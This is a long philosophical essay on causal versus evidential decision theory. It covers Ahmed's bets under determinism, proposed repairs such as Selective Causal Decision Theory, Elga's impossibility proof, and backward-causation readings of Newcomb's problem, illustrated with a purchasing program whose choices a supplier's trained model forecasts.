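Suzie believes in determinism. She also believes that she chooses freely, at least in the sense that a theory of rational choice should apply to her. Billy offers her two bets on a proposition, P. She accepts Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the world would cause her to take Bet 2.

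| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** (raise hand) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| **Bet 2** (lower hand) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie cannot influence the past, so CDT gives P the same probability, q, whichever bet it is evaluating:

U(Bet 1) = q × $10 − (1 − q) × $1 = q × $11 − $1

U(Bet 2) = q × $1 − (1 − q) × $10 = q × $11 − $10

Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 at every value of q, so CDT recommends it. But Suzie knows that only two of the four outcomes can occur. If she raises her hand, the past determined that she would, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. EDT therefore values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1. Ahmed adds that a bookmaker could keep offering these bets to someone who always raises her hand and win $1 from her each time.

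Another post on Schwarz's blog, *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, points out that on Billy's wording, the truth of P may be partly under Suzie's control, because if the past causes her to lower her hand, then she lowers it. In Ahmed's exact version, P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of the *actual* world, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand. "The actual world" means our world even when we evaluate P in an imagined one, so whether P is true in an imagined world depends only on that world's state on that day. Lewis's closest worlds all match ours on that day, so P has the same truth value whichever hand movement we imagine.

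Ahmed argues that CDT is not entitled to leave the two outcomes that cannot occur out of the table. Without them, CDT would compare −$1 with $1 and recommend Bet 2. But before she decides, Suzie gives P some probability above zero, and CDT has to apply that probability to both bets. The $10 therefore counts in favour of Bet 1, even though Suzie cannot win it.

Ahmed also sorts the same four payoffs by whether the laws of nature hold for the next five minutes. Raising her hand (Bet 1) loses Suzie $1 if they hold and wins her $10 if they fail. Lowering it wins her $1 if they hold and loses her $10 if they fail. Bet 1 is then a bet at ten to one that a law of nature will fail, although Suzie is certain that none will.

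### The companion bet on the laws

Ahmed's second case appeared in *Causal Decision Theory* (2013). *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) describes it using a scientist who is finishing a paper on whether a deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. Her confidence in L is just below 1. She must end the paper by either endorsing or denying L, and she cares only about stating the truth. A true statement is worth 1 to her and a false one is worth 0. She should obviously endorse L.

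On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, CDT permits her to deny L, however good her evidence for it. Suppose she would be right if she endorsed L. Then L is true in the closest worlds where she endorses it. Those worlds share our past, so our past and L together determine that she endorses L. The closest worlds where she denies L also share our past, so L must be false in them and her denial must be true. Therefore, whenever she would be right if she endorsed L, she would also be right if she denied it. Being right if she denied L is then at least as probable as being right if she endorsed it, so CDT never ranks endorsing above denying.

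Lewis's rule causes a different problem in each case. Suzie loses because the rule holds the past fixed, and the scientist may deny L because the rule lets the laws change. Ahmed's 2013 paper claims that CDT can escape only through a modification that makes free choice incompatible with determinism.

### Holding other things fixed

An obvious repair is to keep the laws fixed and let the past vary. Jeremy Goodman and Cian Dorr defend accounts of counterfactuals on which, if you had acted otherwise, the same laws would have held and the past would have been slightly different. The past might differ only in the exact arrangement of some atoms, which need not change a supplier's forecast. Kment agrees that, on these accounts, CDT gives the right answer on both of Ahmed's bets. If Suzie had raised her hand, P would have been false, so Bet 1 is worth −$1.

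The problem returns when the payoff depends on the past in a different way. Williamson and Sandgren change the question the scientist must answer to whether the universe was ever in a particular state, H. She is nearly certain that it was, and she also accepts determinism. If the past would have been different had she denied H, then CDT permits her to deny it, by the same reasoning as before. Kment's counterexample is closer to Suzie's bet. He changes P to the proposition that the laws, whatever they are, and yesterday's *actual* state together determine that you keep your arm down. If the laws stay fixed whatever you do, then your act doesn't affect whether P is true. Raising your arm is then again $9 better in each column, but certain to lose $1.

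Williamson and Sandgren propose holding both the past and the laws fixed by using impossible worlds, an idea they take from Daniel Nolan. In such a world, the past and the laws determine that the scientist endorses L, but she denies it anyway. Apart from that impossibility, the world is as orderly as it can be. If L is true, it would still have been true had she denied it, so CDT recommends that she endorse L whenever she thinks it more likely true than false.

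For readers who dislike impossible worlds, Williamson and Sandgren also suggest interpreting the scientist's question as one about the laws of the actual world, which a small miracle in an imagined world does not affect. If someone insists that the bet concerns the laws of whatever world her act would lead to, Williamson and Sandgren reply that defenders of CDT can refuse to treat it as a coherent decision.

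Neither proposal helps Suzie. Bet 1 dominates Bet 2 because P is held fixed, and both proposals hold P fixed more firmly. The table shows what CDT recommends under each rule.

| What stays fixed when we imagine the other act | Suzie's bet | Endorse or deny L | Endorse or deny H |
|---|---|---|---|
| The past, with a small miracle (Lewis) | Bet 1 | May deny L | Endorse H |
| The laws, with a different past (Goodman and Dorr) | Bet 2 | Endorse L | May deny H |
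| Both, in an impossible world (Williamson and Sandgren) | Bet 1 | Endorse L | Endorse H |

### Leaving out what the laws forbid

Some causal decision theorists deny that Suzie has a decision to make. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) discusses a version of this reply from James Joyce, who argued in 2016 that whatever the agent does, she could not have done otherwise and so could not have done better. If each state in the table allows only one act, the agent is working out a fact about herself rather than choosing. Joyce can still count ordinary choices as decisions. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can describe the states as "rain" and "no rain", without mentioning what determines her choice. Suzie cannot, because her payoff depends on what the past determines.

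Joyce's reply prevents CDT from recommending Bet 1, but it gives Suzie no advice, even though she can work out that one movement of her hand earns a dollar and the other costs one. Sandgren and Williamson strengthen the objection with a case in which one option can only end in a gain of 100, while the other ends in a loss of 100 or a gain of 200, depending on which of two pasts is actual. Someone nearly sure of the past in which the second option loses should take the first, and someone nearly sure of the other past should take the second. They can't get this advice if they don't face a decision.

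According to Williamson and Sandgren, Toby Solomon reaches the related conclusion that an agent has to reject the possibility of determinism, at least while she is deciding. Rejecting that possibility would not stop Suzie from losing her dollar, because Bet 1 would still be $9 better in each column and CDT would still recommend it. Once she has raised her hand and returned to her usual beliefs, she will be certain that she has lost.

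Sandgren and Williamson's Selective Causal Decision Theory does what Ahmed said CDT could not do. Before calculating an act's value, the agent leaves out every outcome she knows would violate the actual laws. She then rescales the probabilities of the remaining states so they add to 1, and calculates expected payoffs as in CDT. For Bet 1 this leaves only the state in which P is false, and for Bet 2 only the state in which P is true. Bet 1 is therefore worth −$1 and Bet 2 is worth $1, so she takes Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, either act is compatible with the laws whether the opaque box is full or empty, so she leaves nothing out and the theory recommends two-boxing.

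Selective Causal Decision Theory also handles an odder bet from their 2021 paper, in which you bet that you will not take that very bet, winning $100 if you are right and losing $10 if you are wrong. CDT recommends this bet to anyone who thinks she is unlikely to take it. But taking the bet guarantees that she loses it, so Selective Causal Decision Theory leaves out the $100 and recommends declining.

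Sandgren and Williamson say they exclude an outcome because of what the agent believes the laws allow, not because her act would be evidence against it. This is their reply to the objection that their proposal may look like EDT under another name, since the excluded outcomes are those that have zero probability given the act. The distinction is clear in Suzie's case but harder to apply when she is less than certain. Suppose she is 99 per cent confident that the truth of P determines Bet 2 and that its falsity determines Bet 1. If she may exclude only what she is certain would break a law, she excludes nothing and takes Bet 1. If high confidence or knowledge is enough, she may still take Bet 2. Sandgren and Williamson remain neutral between these options. The strict rule is awkward because hardly anyone is completely certain of determinism, and the smallest doubt would switch Suzie to a bet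 she still expects to lose.

Kment avoids this sudden switch. He proposes that you evaluate each option assuming it is compatible with all the facts your decision does not affect. For Bet 1, those facts must include a past that leads to a raised hand, so P is false and the bet loses $1. Bet 2 wins $1. More generally, you use EDT assuming that unaffected facts determine your act, use CDT assuming they don't, and average the two results, weighted by your confidence in each assumption.

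This has a large effect on Newcomb's problem. Suppose the weight on EDT is the purchasing agent's probability that unaffected facts determine its act, and that R = 0.9 on either assumption. EDT favours one-boxing by $799,000, and CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000. The weighted average favours one-boxing when the probability of determination exceeds 1 in 800. A deterministic program whose model of itself is accurate should therefore leave the rebate. Kment accepts that his theory disagrees with orthodox CDT about some versions of Newcomb's problem, and he restricts the dominance principle to allow for this. A committed two-boxer will consider this a serious drawback, even though the theory gets Suzie's bet right.

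### Elga's proof and Fusco's reply

Elga (2021) proves in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* that no theory can deal with all these cases if it values an act by its expected payoff on the supposition that the agent performs it. This very large family of theories includes EDT and most versions of CDT, which differ only in how supposing an act changes the agent's probabilities. The proof also covers any undiscovered form of CDT that belongs to the family.

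Elga uses two problems with the same acts and the same initial probabilities. In the first, you raise your hand to endorse a deterministic theory D or keep it down to deny D, and you think D is more likely true than false. In the second, you strongly want a proposition H to be true and slightly prefer to keep your hand down. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, implies that you raise your hand. The second problem has the payoffs of a Newcomb problem, where H corresponds to the million and keeping your hand down corresponds to two-boxing. Elga asks whether a theory of this kind can recommend raising your hand in the first problem and keeping it down in the second.

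On the supposition that you raise your hand, let *a* be the probability that H and D are both true and *b* the probability that H is true and D false. D cannot be true with H false, because the state in 1900 would then have led you to keep your hand down. On the supposition that you keep your hand down, H and D cannot both be true. Let *d* be the probability that H is true and D false on that supposition, and *f* the probability that both are false. The two recommendations then require:

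- To recommend endorsing D, the theory must make endorsing more likely to be right than denying: *a* > *d* + *f*.
- To recommend keeping your hand down in the second problem, however small the bonus is beside the prize, it must make H at least as likely on that supposition as on the other: *d* ≥ *a* + *b*.

Together these give *a* > *a* + *b* + *f*, which is impossible because no probability is negative. A causal decision theorist must therefore reject the bet on D, reject the dominance argument in at least this case, or abandon the whole family of theories. Elga finds some way to defend each and does not choose among them. Kment restricts the dominance argument, as do Sandgren and Williamson. Supposition could also work differently in different problems, holding the laws fixed when the payoff depends on the laws and the past fixed when it depends on the past. Elga worries that the payoff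 in a single problem may depend on both.

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) objects to the assumption that both problems use the same probabilities. Learning the prizes can change how likely you think you are to perform each act, and so what you think a good predictor has forecast. Suppose you are 75 per cent confident that you will stay in Hoboken tonight rather than take the bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she forecast that you would stay, and $15 in Secaucus if she forecast that you would go. Under CDT, staying is worth about $7.50 and going about $3.75. As you lean towards staying, you become more confident that the money is in Hoboken, which makes staying look better still.

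Suppose instead that the predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she forecast that you would stay, and that you will get a separate $5 in Secaucus if you go. Going leaves you $5 better off whichever forecast she made, so CDT recommends the bus, and you become surer that she forecast you would take it. You start with the same probabilities in both problems but choose different acts, and your probabilities differ by the time you act. Fusco concludes that Elga's algebra is correct but does not rule out an agent who starts with the same probabilities in both problems and gives the causal decision theorist's preferred answer to each.

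Fusco's reply answers Elga's proof, but it does not make CDT's advice to Suzie any better. Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 at every value of q, so it stays the better bet however confident she is about what she will do. As she becomes surer that she will raise her hand, q approaches zero, and the value of Bet 1 falls towards −$1 and that of Bet 2 towards −$10. She raises her hand expecting to lose $1 and believing that she would otherwise have lost $10.

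### What a fixed future gives the agent

Suzie's bet has the structure of Newcomb's problem, and Fusco treats the laws of nature as a predictor. Suzie's belief in determinism is enough to make her certain that P matches her act, even if no one has examined her or fitted a model to her past choices. Ahmed thinks this makes his case harder to dismiss than Newcomb's. Richard Jeffrey remarked that only a "space cadet" would believe in the supernatural predictor, whereas many sensible people believe in determinism. Ahmed reports that everyone he informally polled, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, including causal decision theorists, who denied that CDT recommends Bet 1. Schwarz agrees with Ahmed about the bet on the laws but not about the bet on the past.

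The certainty of the match matters more than the absence of a predictor. Nobody who raises her hand ever collects the $10. With the supplier's model, one two-boxer in ten leaves with $1,001,000, so some agents do get the outcome that makes two-boxing attractive. Ahmed tries to extend his argument to laws that involve chance. Let Q be a fact about the distant past, and suppose the laws make it 80 per cent likely that Q is true if Suzie lowers her hand and false if she raises it. Raising her hand wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if not, while lowering it wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if not. CDT prefers raising by $2 either way, but raising loses 20 cents on average and lowering gains 20 cents. However, this is a Newcomb problem with R = 0.8, so it lacks the special force of a bet that nobody can win, and a two-boxer can answer it just as she answers the original.

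If the purchasing agent learns that Monday's facts already determined its act, it can infer that some of those facts match its act perfectly, but it cannot infer that the forecast is one of them. It still has to compare its options, and R is still 0.9, so EDT and CDT disagree as before. Determinism makes a difference if the payoff depends directly on what the past determined, as Suzie's does, or if the agent follows a rule like Kment's.

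Ahmed thinks the case shows that a deliberating agent should think of the past as open in one respect, an idea he develops in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, his book on EDT. On this view, Suzie chooses between whole histories that differ before her act as well as after it. She can think this without believing that her hand affects the year 10 million BC. A defender of CDT could say that it does, which would let CDT recommend Bet 2. Ahmed replies that under determinism, everything anyone does would then cause its own causes, and he doubts that a view with this consequence could still be a theory of causation.

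## Reading the forecast as an effect of the later choice

A defender of CDT could instead say that a choice affects the predictor's forecast, which is much more recent than 10 million BC, the year Suzie's hand would have to affect. The contents of the opaque box would then depend on the act, and the dominance argument would fail, because comparing the acts within each column of the payoff table makes sense only if the act has no influence on which column is actual. Without that condition, someone could refuse a flu vaccination on the grounds that they will either catch flu or not, and in either case would rather not have a sore arm. This is bad reasoning because the vaccination makes flu less likely. On the backward-causation reading, two-boxing similarly makes an empty box more likely, even though the box is filled or left empty before the choice.

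CDT then agrees with EDT. Suppose that each act causes the matching forecast with probability 0.9. The probability of the forecast "one box" is no longer the same for both acts. It is 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.1 if it takes two:

U(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

U(two boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

These are EDT's values, and both rules recommend one-boxing. *"Click!" Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu, 2018) points out that causalists and evidentialists can agree in this way about what to do if the causal facts are not what they first seem.

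CDT can recommend one-boxing even if the agent is unsure about backward causation, because it averages over the causal hypotheses that the agent takes seriously. Let c be the agent's probability that the choice causes the forecast, with R = 0.9 either way. The arithmetic is the same as for Kment's weighted average, so CDT recommends one-boxing when c exceeds 1 in 800. A causalist who thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that later choices cause the forecasts of Nozick's alien should therefore take one box. For the supplier's model, even a probability of 1 in 800 is hard to defend, because engineers can trace how the log and the training code produced Monday's output.

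Backward causation means helping to make the past what it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) distinguishes this from making the past different from what it was, which is incoherent. If the agent takes one box on Tuesday and finds the million, the box was already full on Monday night, partly because of that choice.

Lewis's account of counterfactuals doesn't allow the later choice to affect the forecast, because it keeps the forecast the same whichever act we imagine. On this account, "If she had taken both, the forecast would have been different" is false even where the choice did cause the forecast. The encyclopedia treats this as a problem for the account, because whether a later event causes an earlier one should depend on the facts. A two-boxer who uses Lewis's rule has assumed that there is no backward causation and needs some other argument against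 it.

### Seeing the effect and preventing the cause

The philosopher Max Black offered such an argument in 1956. In the encyclopedia's version, Houdini says how a coin will land a minute before someone tosses it, and he is nearly always right. Suppose the toss causes his answer. After he answers, anyone can pocket the coin or lay it down with the opposite side up, so his answer exists without the toss that was supposed to cause it. Since people can always intervene like this, Black concluded that the toss never causes the answer. Philosophers call this the bilking argument, from an old word for cheating.

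If Houdini answers just as often and as confidently when someone pockets the coin to prevent a toss, then something other than a toss produces those answers, and it probably produces the rest too. We would draw the same conclusion about a light that came on just as often when nobody pressed the switch. One can correctly reply that this isn't proof, because preventing a toss shows only that this particular toss caused nothing, and tosses might still cause Houdini's answers when nobody interferes.

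Dummett's *Bringing About the Past* (1964) defends the idea of backward causation with a story that Schmidt's *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* (1998) retells. The young men of a tribe travel for two days, hunt lions for two days and spend two days coming home. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt is over after the fourth. In his experience, the men have been brave when he danced and not otherwise. On the fifth day he does not yet know how they behaved, and he feels that he can choose whether to keep dancing.

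To bilk the chief, someone could bring him news on the fifth day that the men were cowards and ask him to dance anyway. If he dances, the correlation between dancing and bravery fails. He cannot consistently believe that his dancing reliably goes with earlier bravery, that he is free to dance or not, and that he can find out beforehand whether the men were brave. Dummett defends the chief by restricting what an agent can know, so the chief keeps the first two beliefs and gives up the third.

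Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, sees no more conceptual difficulty in causing past events than in causing future ones, but argues that the restriction is unnecessary. According to the encyclopedia, Garrett later suggested that preventing Houdini's toss could have caused his earlier answer. That would answer Black's objection to backward causation, but it would not help a one-boxer. She needs one-boxing to cause the forecast "one box", and if any later event might have caused the forecast, it need not match her choice.

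Newcomb's problem meets Dummett's condition because the agent chooses without knowing the forecast, so the bilking argument cannot rule out backward causation there. But a link between forecast and choice that holds only while the forecast is hidden is not evidence for backward causation either. If the agent's policy produced both the forecast and the choice, revealing the forecast would also break the link, because the agent would have new information to act on.

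### An agent that defies its forecast

Suppose the supplier prints its forecast on the outside of the voucher. The purchasing agent can then do the opposite of whatever it reads. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, points out that this doesn't require metaphysical free will. A deterministic program can follow the rule "if the forecast is that I do A, do B, and if it is that I do B, do A". The table shows which printed forecasts could be correct for four simple programs.

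| Program | Act if it reads "one box" | Act if it reads "two boxes" | Forecasts that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leaves the rebate | One-boxes | One-boxes | "One box" |
| Always takes the rebate | Two-boxes | Two-boxes | "Two boxes" |
| Obeys the forecast | One-boxes | Two-boxes | Either |
| Defies the forecast | Two-boxes | One-boxes | Neither |

No predictor can print a correct forecast for the defiant program, because the program's purchase depends on the forecast and defies it. This is true even of a supplier that could see Tuesday's purchase on Monday. For the ordinary supplier there is no paradox, and the printed forecast is wrong.

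Craig's *Tachyons, Time Travel, and Divine Omniscience* recounts a similar puzzle, which William Newcomb helped to devise, about signals that travel faster than light and so, for some observers, backward in time. A agrees to send B a message at three o'clock, to arrive at two, if and only if A has received nothing from B at one. B agrees to send a message at two, to arrive at one, if and only if A's message has arrived. The exchange then takes place if and only if it does not. Many physicists and philosophers concluded that such signals are impossible. Paul Horwich replied that it follows only that nobody *will* carry out such a pact, not that nobody could. Craig compares this reply to his own answer to fatalists, in which God's belief depends on the act without being its effect. But the defiant program takes a few lines to write, and if a supplier used such signals to print forecasts, it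 would be strange for some accident to stop the program every time.

Cavalcanti concludes that the choosing agent must not have access to whatever determines the forecast, even if other people do. He applies this to George Schlesinger's well-wisher, who can see into the opaque box and would always advise taking both boxes. He answers that this advice gives the agent no information, because it is the same whatever the box contains. That is true, but the two-boxer's point is that she already knows what a better-informed friend would want her to do, and that is usually a good reason to do it.

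Cavalcanti also considers artificial agents. He says predicting a program is no mystery, since one can run another copy with the same inputs. He imagines a program whose inputs include predictions of its own output, which it has found to be right more often than not. A company must decide whether to build such agents on CDT or on EDT (which he calls Bayesian decision theory), and he thinks it should clearly choose EDT.

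This example has a gap, because if the forecast for the current purchase is one of the inputs, the supplier cannot run an exact copy until it has a forecast to give the copy. It could try each forecast in turn and keep one that matches the copy's choice, but none would work for the defiant program. EDT would also lose its advantage. An EDT agent that reads the forecast, and trusts the supplier to have acted on it, knows that the voucher holds the credit if the forecast is "one box" and is empty if it is "two boxes", so it takes the rebate either way. The company has a reason to prefer EDT only if the program learns how accurate earlier forecasts were but does not see the one for the current purchase.

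### Schmidt's dwarfs

A predictor could be repeatedly right for several reasons. The choice might influence the forecast, or the forecast might influence the choice, for example if the predictor hypnotised the player. Something earlier, such as the player's character, might influence both. Or the predictor could cheat by filling the box after seeing the choice. CDT recommends one-boxing if the choice influences the forecast or if the predictor cheats, because the act affects the contents only in those cases. Schmidt quotes Mackie as saying in 1977 that one could defend one-boxing on the "extravagant" assumption of backward causation. Mackie held that the player cannot affect what is in the box, and that the game "simply cannot occur".

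Schmidt tried to show that it could occur without any signal into the past. His story takes place in a deterministic universe without quantum effects. You wake on your birthday to find two open boxes, one with a cheque for £1,000 and the other apparently empty. A note explains that the second box contains a cheque too small to see, for either £1,000,000 or nothing. You have one minute to take the £1,000 cheque or leave it to burn. Tiny beings called "the dwarfs", made of much smaller particles than we are, wrote the note. They have measured the particles in your body and surroundings so accurately that they can calculate your behaviour 24 hours ahead, much as astronomers calculate the motion of planets. They wrote the tiny cheque a day ago. Thousands of other people have played, and everyone who left the £1,000 received the million.

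The dwarfs satisfy Neal's requirement that the predictor be part of the physical world and not see the future directly. They also satisfy Dummett's condition. A dwarf can move our particles only by tiny amounts, so anything it does takes more than 24 hours to affect something large enough for us to notice. The dwarfs therefore cannot tell you in time what they wrote. Schmidt uses the same delay to show that the influences in his story cannot form a causal loop. The player's influence reaches back at most 24 hours, and a dwarf's influence takes at least 24 hours and one minute to reach the human world.

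Schmidt admits that neither matter nor energy travels from the choice to the cheque, and that the earlier arrangement of particles caused both. But he denies that this common cause rules out backward causation, because in a deterministic universe every pair of events has a common cause in some earlier state. If sharing a cause were enough to show that one event did not cause the other, no event would ever cause another.

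Schmidt's positive argument comes from how people would talk. A player leaves the £1,000 *in order that* the dwarfs will have written the larger sum, and we normally count a means among the causes of its end. We also hold people responsible for what they knowingly cause. In another version of the game, robots kill a dwarf if and only if they predict that the player will take the £1,000. Schmidt imagines a court convicting a player who took the money. The dwarfs' engineers would explain both the killing and the choice mechanically, by the particles that led to them. Humans cannot follow such an explanation, and Schmidt thinks they would come to say that the player's greed caused the earlier death. He treats causation as a practical concept rather than a fundamental feature of the world, and concludes that by human standards the story contains backward causation.

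Ćirković and Cvetićanin, in *Backward Causation, Isolation and the Pursuit of Justice*, doubt that the dwarfs could make their forecast. Astronomers can predict the planets' motion because the solar system is well isolated: other stars are at least ten thousand times farther away than the planets are from each other. A player is not isolated from the bed, last night's dinner or the people nearby. In Newtonian physics, gravity acts instantly over any distance, so an exact forecast would need data from the entire universe. If nothing travels faster than light, the dwarfs need data only from within 24 light-hours, but data from the edge of that region takes 24 hours to arrive, leaving no time for the calculation.

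This is a serious difficulty for Schmidt, who needs infallible forecasts. It does not arise for Newcomb's problem, because the problem works with a fallible predictor such as the supplier's model, which does not track individual particles.

Their other objection concerns the trial, where the defence calls a dwarf engineer who has predicted the jury's verdict and sealed it in an envelope. If the jury convicts and the prediction was "guilty", the jurors were subject to the same necessity as the defendant, and Ćirković and Cvetićanin ask how they can then judge him. They think the only consistent verdict is an acquittal. But the engineer would have predicted an acquittal just as accurately, so the prediction is no reason to prefer either verdict. A correct forecast also doesn't show that the jurors had no alternative, just as it doesn't show that the player had none.

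Schmidt's argument is weakest in its reply about common causes. Two-boxers ask what would happen to the cheque if something changed the choice without changing the earlier state that determined both. They do not rely merely on both having been determined by that state. Striking a match passes this test even in a deterministic universe, because if someone had wet the match just before the strike, there would have been no flame. But if something the dwarfs had failed to measure had jogged the player's hand at the last second, the tiny cheque would have been the same.

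The dwarfs themselves seem to see it this way. In their letter, they advise the player to leave the £1,000, but add that this advice is useful only before they make their forecast. Advice given before the forecast influences the player's brain, which then influences both the forecast and the choice. All of this causation runs forward in time. When Schmidt says that a player leaves the £1,000 as a means to the million, he assumes that leaving it helps bring the million about, which a two-boxer denies.

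### Causation from the agent's point of view

*Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) starts from Newcomb problems and defends a modest subjectivism about causation, which ties causation to the agent's point of view. Price draws on Lewis's remark that perhaps only a subjectivist can understand objective chance. On this kind of view, to call A a cause of B is roughly to say that someone deciding whether to do A should treat doing it as making B more likely, given everything else they know. The definition does not mention time, so the agent's choice counts as a cause of the earlier forecast if it remains good evidence about the forecast after the agent has taken account of all it knows. Cavalcanti cites Price's earlier work for the related idea that the probabilities CDT uses should tend to agree with the agent's ordinary ones, in which case CDT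 and EDT would no longer conflict.

Some correlations fail this test. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene found in 20 per cent of smokers and 2 per cent of non-smokers almost always does. Fred values smoking at 1 and cancer at −100. In Cavalcanti's calculation, the expected value under EDT is 0.2 × (−99) + 0.8 × 1 = −19 for smoking and 0.02 × (−100) = −2 for not smoking, so Fred should not smoke. Under CDT he should smoke, because he is better off by 1 whether or not he has the gene. Most people agree with CDT here. It would be a problem for Price if giving up cigarettes counted as a cause of having been born without the gene.

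The usual answer, which Horgan proposed and Price among others developed, is that the gene affects Fred's choice through his desires. Once Fred has taken into account how much he wants to smoke, which he already knows, smoking gives him no further evidence about his genes. So on Price's view smoking is not a cause of his genes, and EDT also permits him to smoke. The purchasing agent's position is different if nothing it knows about itself removes the correlation between its choice and Monday's forecast.

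A causalist can change the example so that the gene acts on Fred's final decision and leaves his desires as they were. Horgan conceded that his answer fails in this version. He thought Fred should then stop smoking, even though stopping would not cause him to lack the gene. Price's account seems to imply that stopping would cause him to lack it, which many people will find as hard to believe as the idea that the baseball player in Nozick's story can choose his father.

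The causalist can also reply more generally that she expects one-boxers to leave rich, because she believes the predictor is skilled at reading whatever produces their choices. Seeing another thousand of them collect the million gives her no reason to change her causal beliefs, since they already led her to expect it. Cavalcanti accepts that this reply is consistent. That consistency is why Lewis could admit that one-boxers do better and still call them irrational.

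Price and Liu argue that the causalist nevertheless faces a dilemma. If she ties causation to the agent's evidence in Price's way, she can either count a reliable link to the past as causal, in which case CDT recommends one-boxing, or reserve "cause" for something narrower, in which case she needs a reason to let it override the evidence. If she denies any such tie, she has to explain why causation should guide choice at all. A two-boxer can answer that we choose in order to make a difference, and that a relation that would still hold if something jogged the agent's hand is one through which the agent can make a difference. A one-boxer will say that this restates the two-boxer's position, and arguments about who ends up richer will not persuade either of them.

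The backward-causation reading was also meant both to justify the agent in treating its choice as a way of getting the million and to explain why the forecast was right. Price's account might provide the justification, but it does not provide the explanation, which still runs from the program's policy through the log to the supplier's model. An engineer who wanted to improve the forecasts would collect more data and would have no use for the fact that Tuesday's choice "caused" Monday's output.

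### A game where the data fit both stories

There may be cases in physics where nobody can inspect the mechanism. Cavalcanti describes a game based on entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated even when they are far apart. Alice in Amsterdam and Charlie in Brisbane each have a long row of sealed boxes, and each of hers is paired with one of his. On every box, the player presses a red or a green button and gets a marble marked +1 or −1. The host multiplies the two numbers from each pair and averages the products separately for each combination of buttons. He then adds the averages for red-red, red-green and green-red, and subtracts the average for green-green. Alice can either decline to play and keep $1,000, or play and win $1,000,000 if the total is above 2.8.

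Suppose that each box holds one number for each button before anyone presses anything. Write a and b for the numbers in Alice's and Charlie's boxes, with subscripts for red and green. The total for one pair is then

a_r × (b_r + b_g) + a_g × (b_r − b_g)

One bracket is always zero and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2. The average over many pairs should then not exceed 2, as long as the numbers in the boxes are independent of the buttons the players press. But quantum mechanics allows an average of 2√2, about 2.83, and in Cavalcanti's story almost everyone who plays wins.

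One explanation is that pressing a button influences the earlier state of the particles. Price has defended backward causation of this kind in quantum mechanics. Another explanation, called superdeterminism, is that something in the past determined both the numbers and the players' choices of button. Both explanations fit all the results. Under CDT, Alice should play if she accepts backward causation. If she accepts superdeterminism, she should decline, because CDT's calculation leaves out any correlation between her choices and numbers she cannot influence, so the expected total is no more than 2.

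Cavalcanti also claims that CDT will give bad advice to anyone who gives superdeterminism any probability above zero, however small, because the host only has to raise the winning total close enough to 2√2. This does not follow. If Alice gives superdeterminism a probability of 1 per cent and backward causation 99 per cent, CDT gives her a 99 per cent chance of winning at any winning total below 2√2, provided there are enough boxes. Playing is worth about $990,000 to her, so she plays. To make her decline, the host has to raise the sure payment, not the winning total, to, say, $995,000, which she would take instead of a nearly certain million. She still loses something by following CDT, and no run of results would change her mind, but the loss shrinks as her confidence in superdeterminism falls.

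In the game, CDT's defenders cannot look up the right causal story. Cavalcanti thinks any real Newcomb problem would be similar, since the hidden factors must stay hidden from the agent. The supplier's log is hidden only because the purchasing agent has not read it. Someone else could read it and would find no trace of Tuesday's purchase.

### Whether this is still Newcomb's problem

If the choice causes the forecast, one-boxing is uncontroversially right. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury has suggested that this partly explains why the puzzle is so compelling. On his account, people are drawn to one box to the extent that they imagine backward causation, and to both boxes to the extent that they exclude it, so people who seem to disagree about one case are actually considering different cases.

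That diagnosis fits some one-boxers but not all. An EDT agent takes one box even though it accepts that its choice has no influence on the contents, so telling it that there is no backward causation does not change its calculation or resolve its disagreement with CDT. Settling the causal facts produces agreement only if both sides already think the choice should be based on those facts.

The agent still has a decision to make under backward causation, though a critic might disagree because one-boxing becomes the only sensible act. One-boxing is clearly the better option, but at R = 0.9 the agent can still take both boxes, and might even find the million.

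Slezak (2013), in *Realizing Newcomb's Problem*, holds that the problem's defining feature is the peculiar apparent link between the choice and the contents the predictor has already settled, and that attempts to find realistic versions have distracted from it. By that standard, literal backward causation replaces the problem with an easier one, because it turns the apparent link into an ordinary influence that runs backward in time. Nozick had set that possibility aside in 1969. Price's version keeps Nozick's boxes, predictor and record of success, but changes the meaning of "cause". A two-boxer can accept the new meaning and still ask why CDT should use it.

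## How a model trained on an agent's behaviour forecasts its choice

The purchasing agent's policy affects the supplier's voucher through the log. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the logged choices, and the fitted model then forecasts the agent's choice from the text of Tuesday's offer. The policy affects Tuesday's act more directly, because the program compares its options without using the log or the model.

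In a causal graph, where an arrow means "influences", two paths start from the policy:

- policy → logged choices → fitted parameters → forecast → voucher
- policy → act

The text of Tuesday's offer also influences both the forecast and the act. The two tend to match because they share causes. Neither affects the other, because the supplier does not use Tuesday's order to make the forecast and the program does not see the forecast.

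In Sjölander's 2026 graph, the agent's decision theory takes the place of the policy. It influences the act directly and through the agent's model of the world. Another variable stands for everything else the predictor uses, such as age, sex and education, and may influence all the other variables. Sjölander lets the decision theory influence the forecast because it might affect a person's eye movements, body language or neural activity, which a predictor could measure. For the purchasing agent, the decision theory influences the forecast through the log. A policy includes more than a decision theory, since two programs that follow CDT can buy different things if they estimate the value of an offer differently.

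If a predictor used only age, sex and education, Sjölander's arrow from decision theory to forecast would be missing, because teaching someone CDT would change none of these facts and so would not change the forecast.

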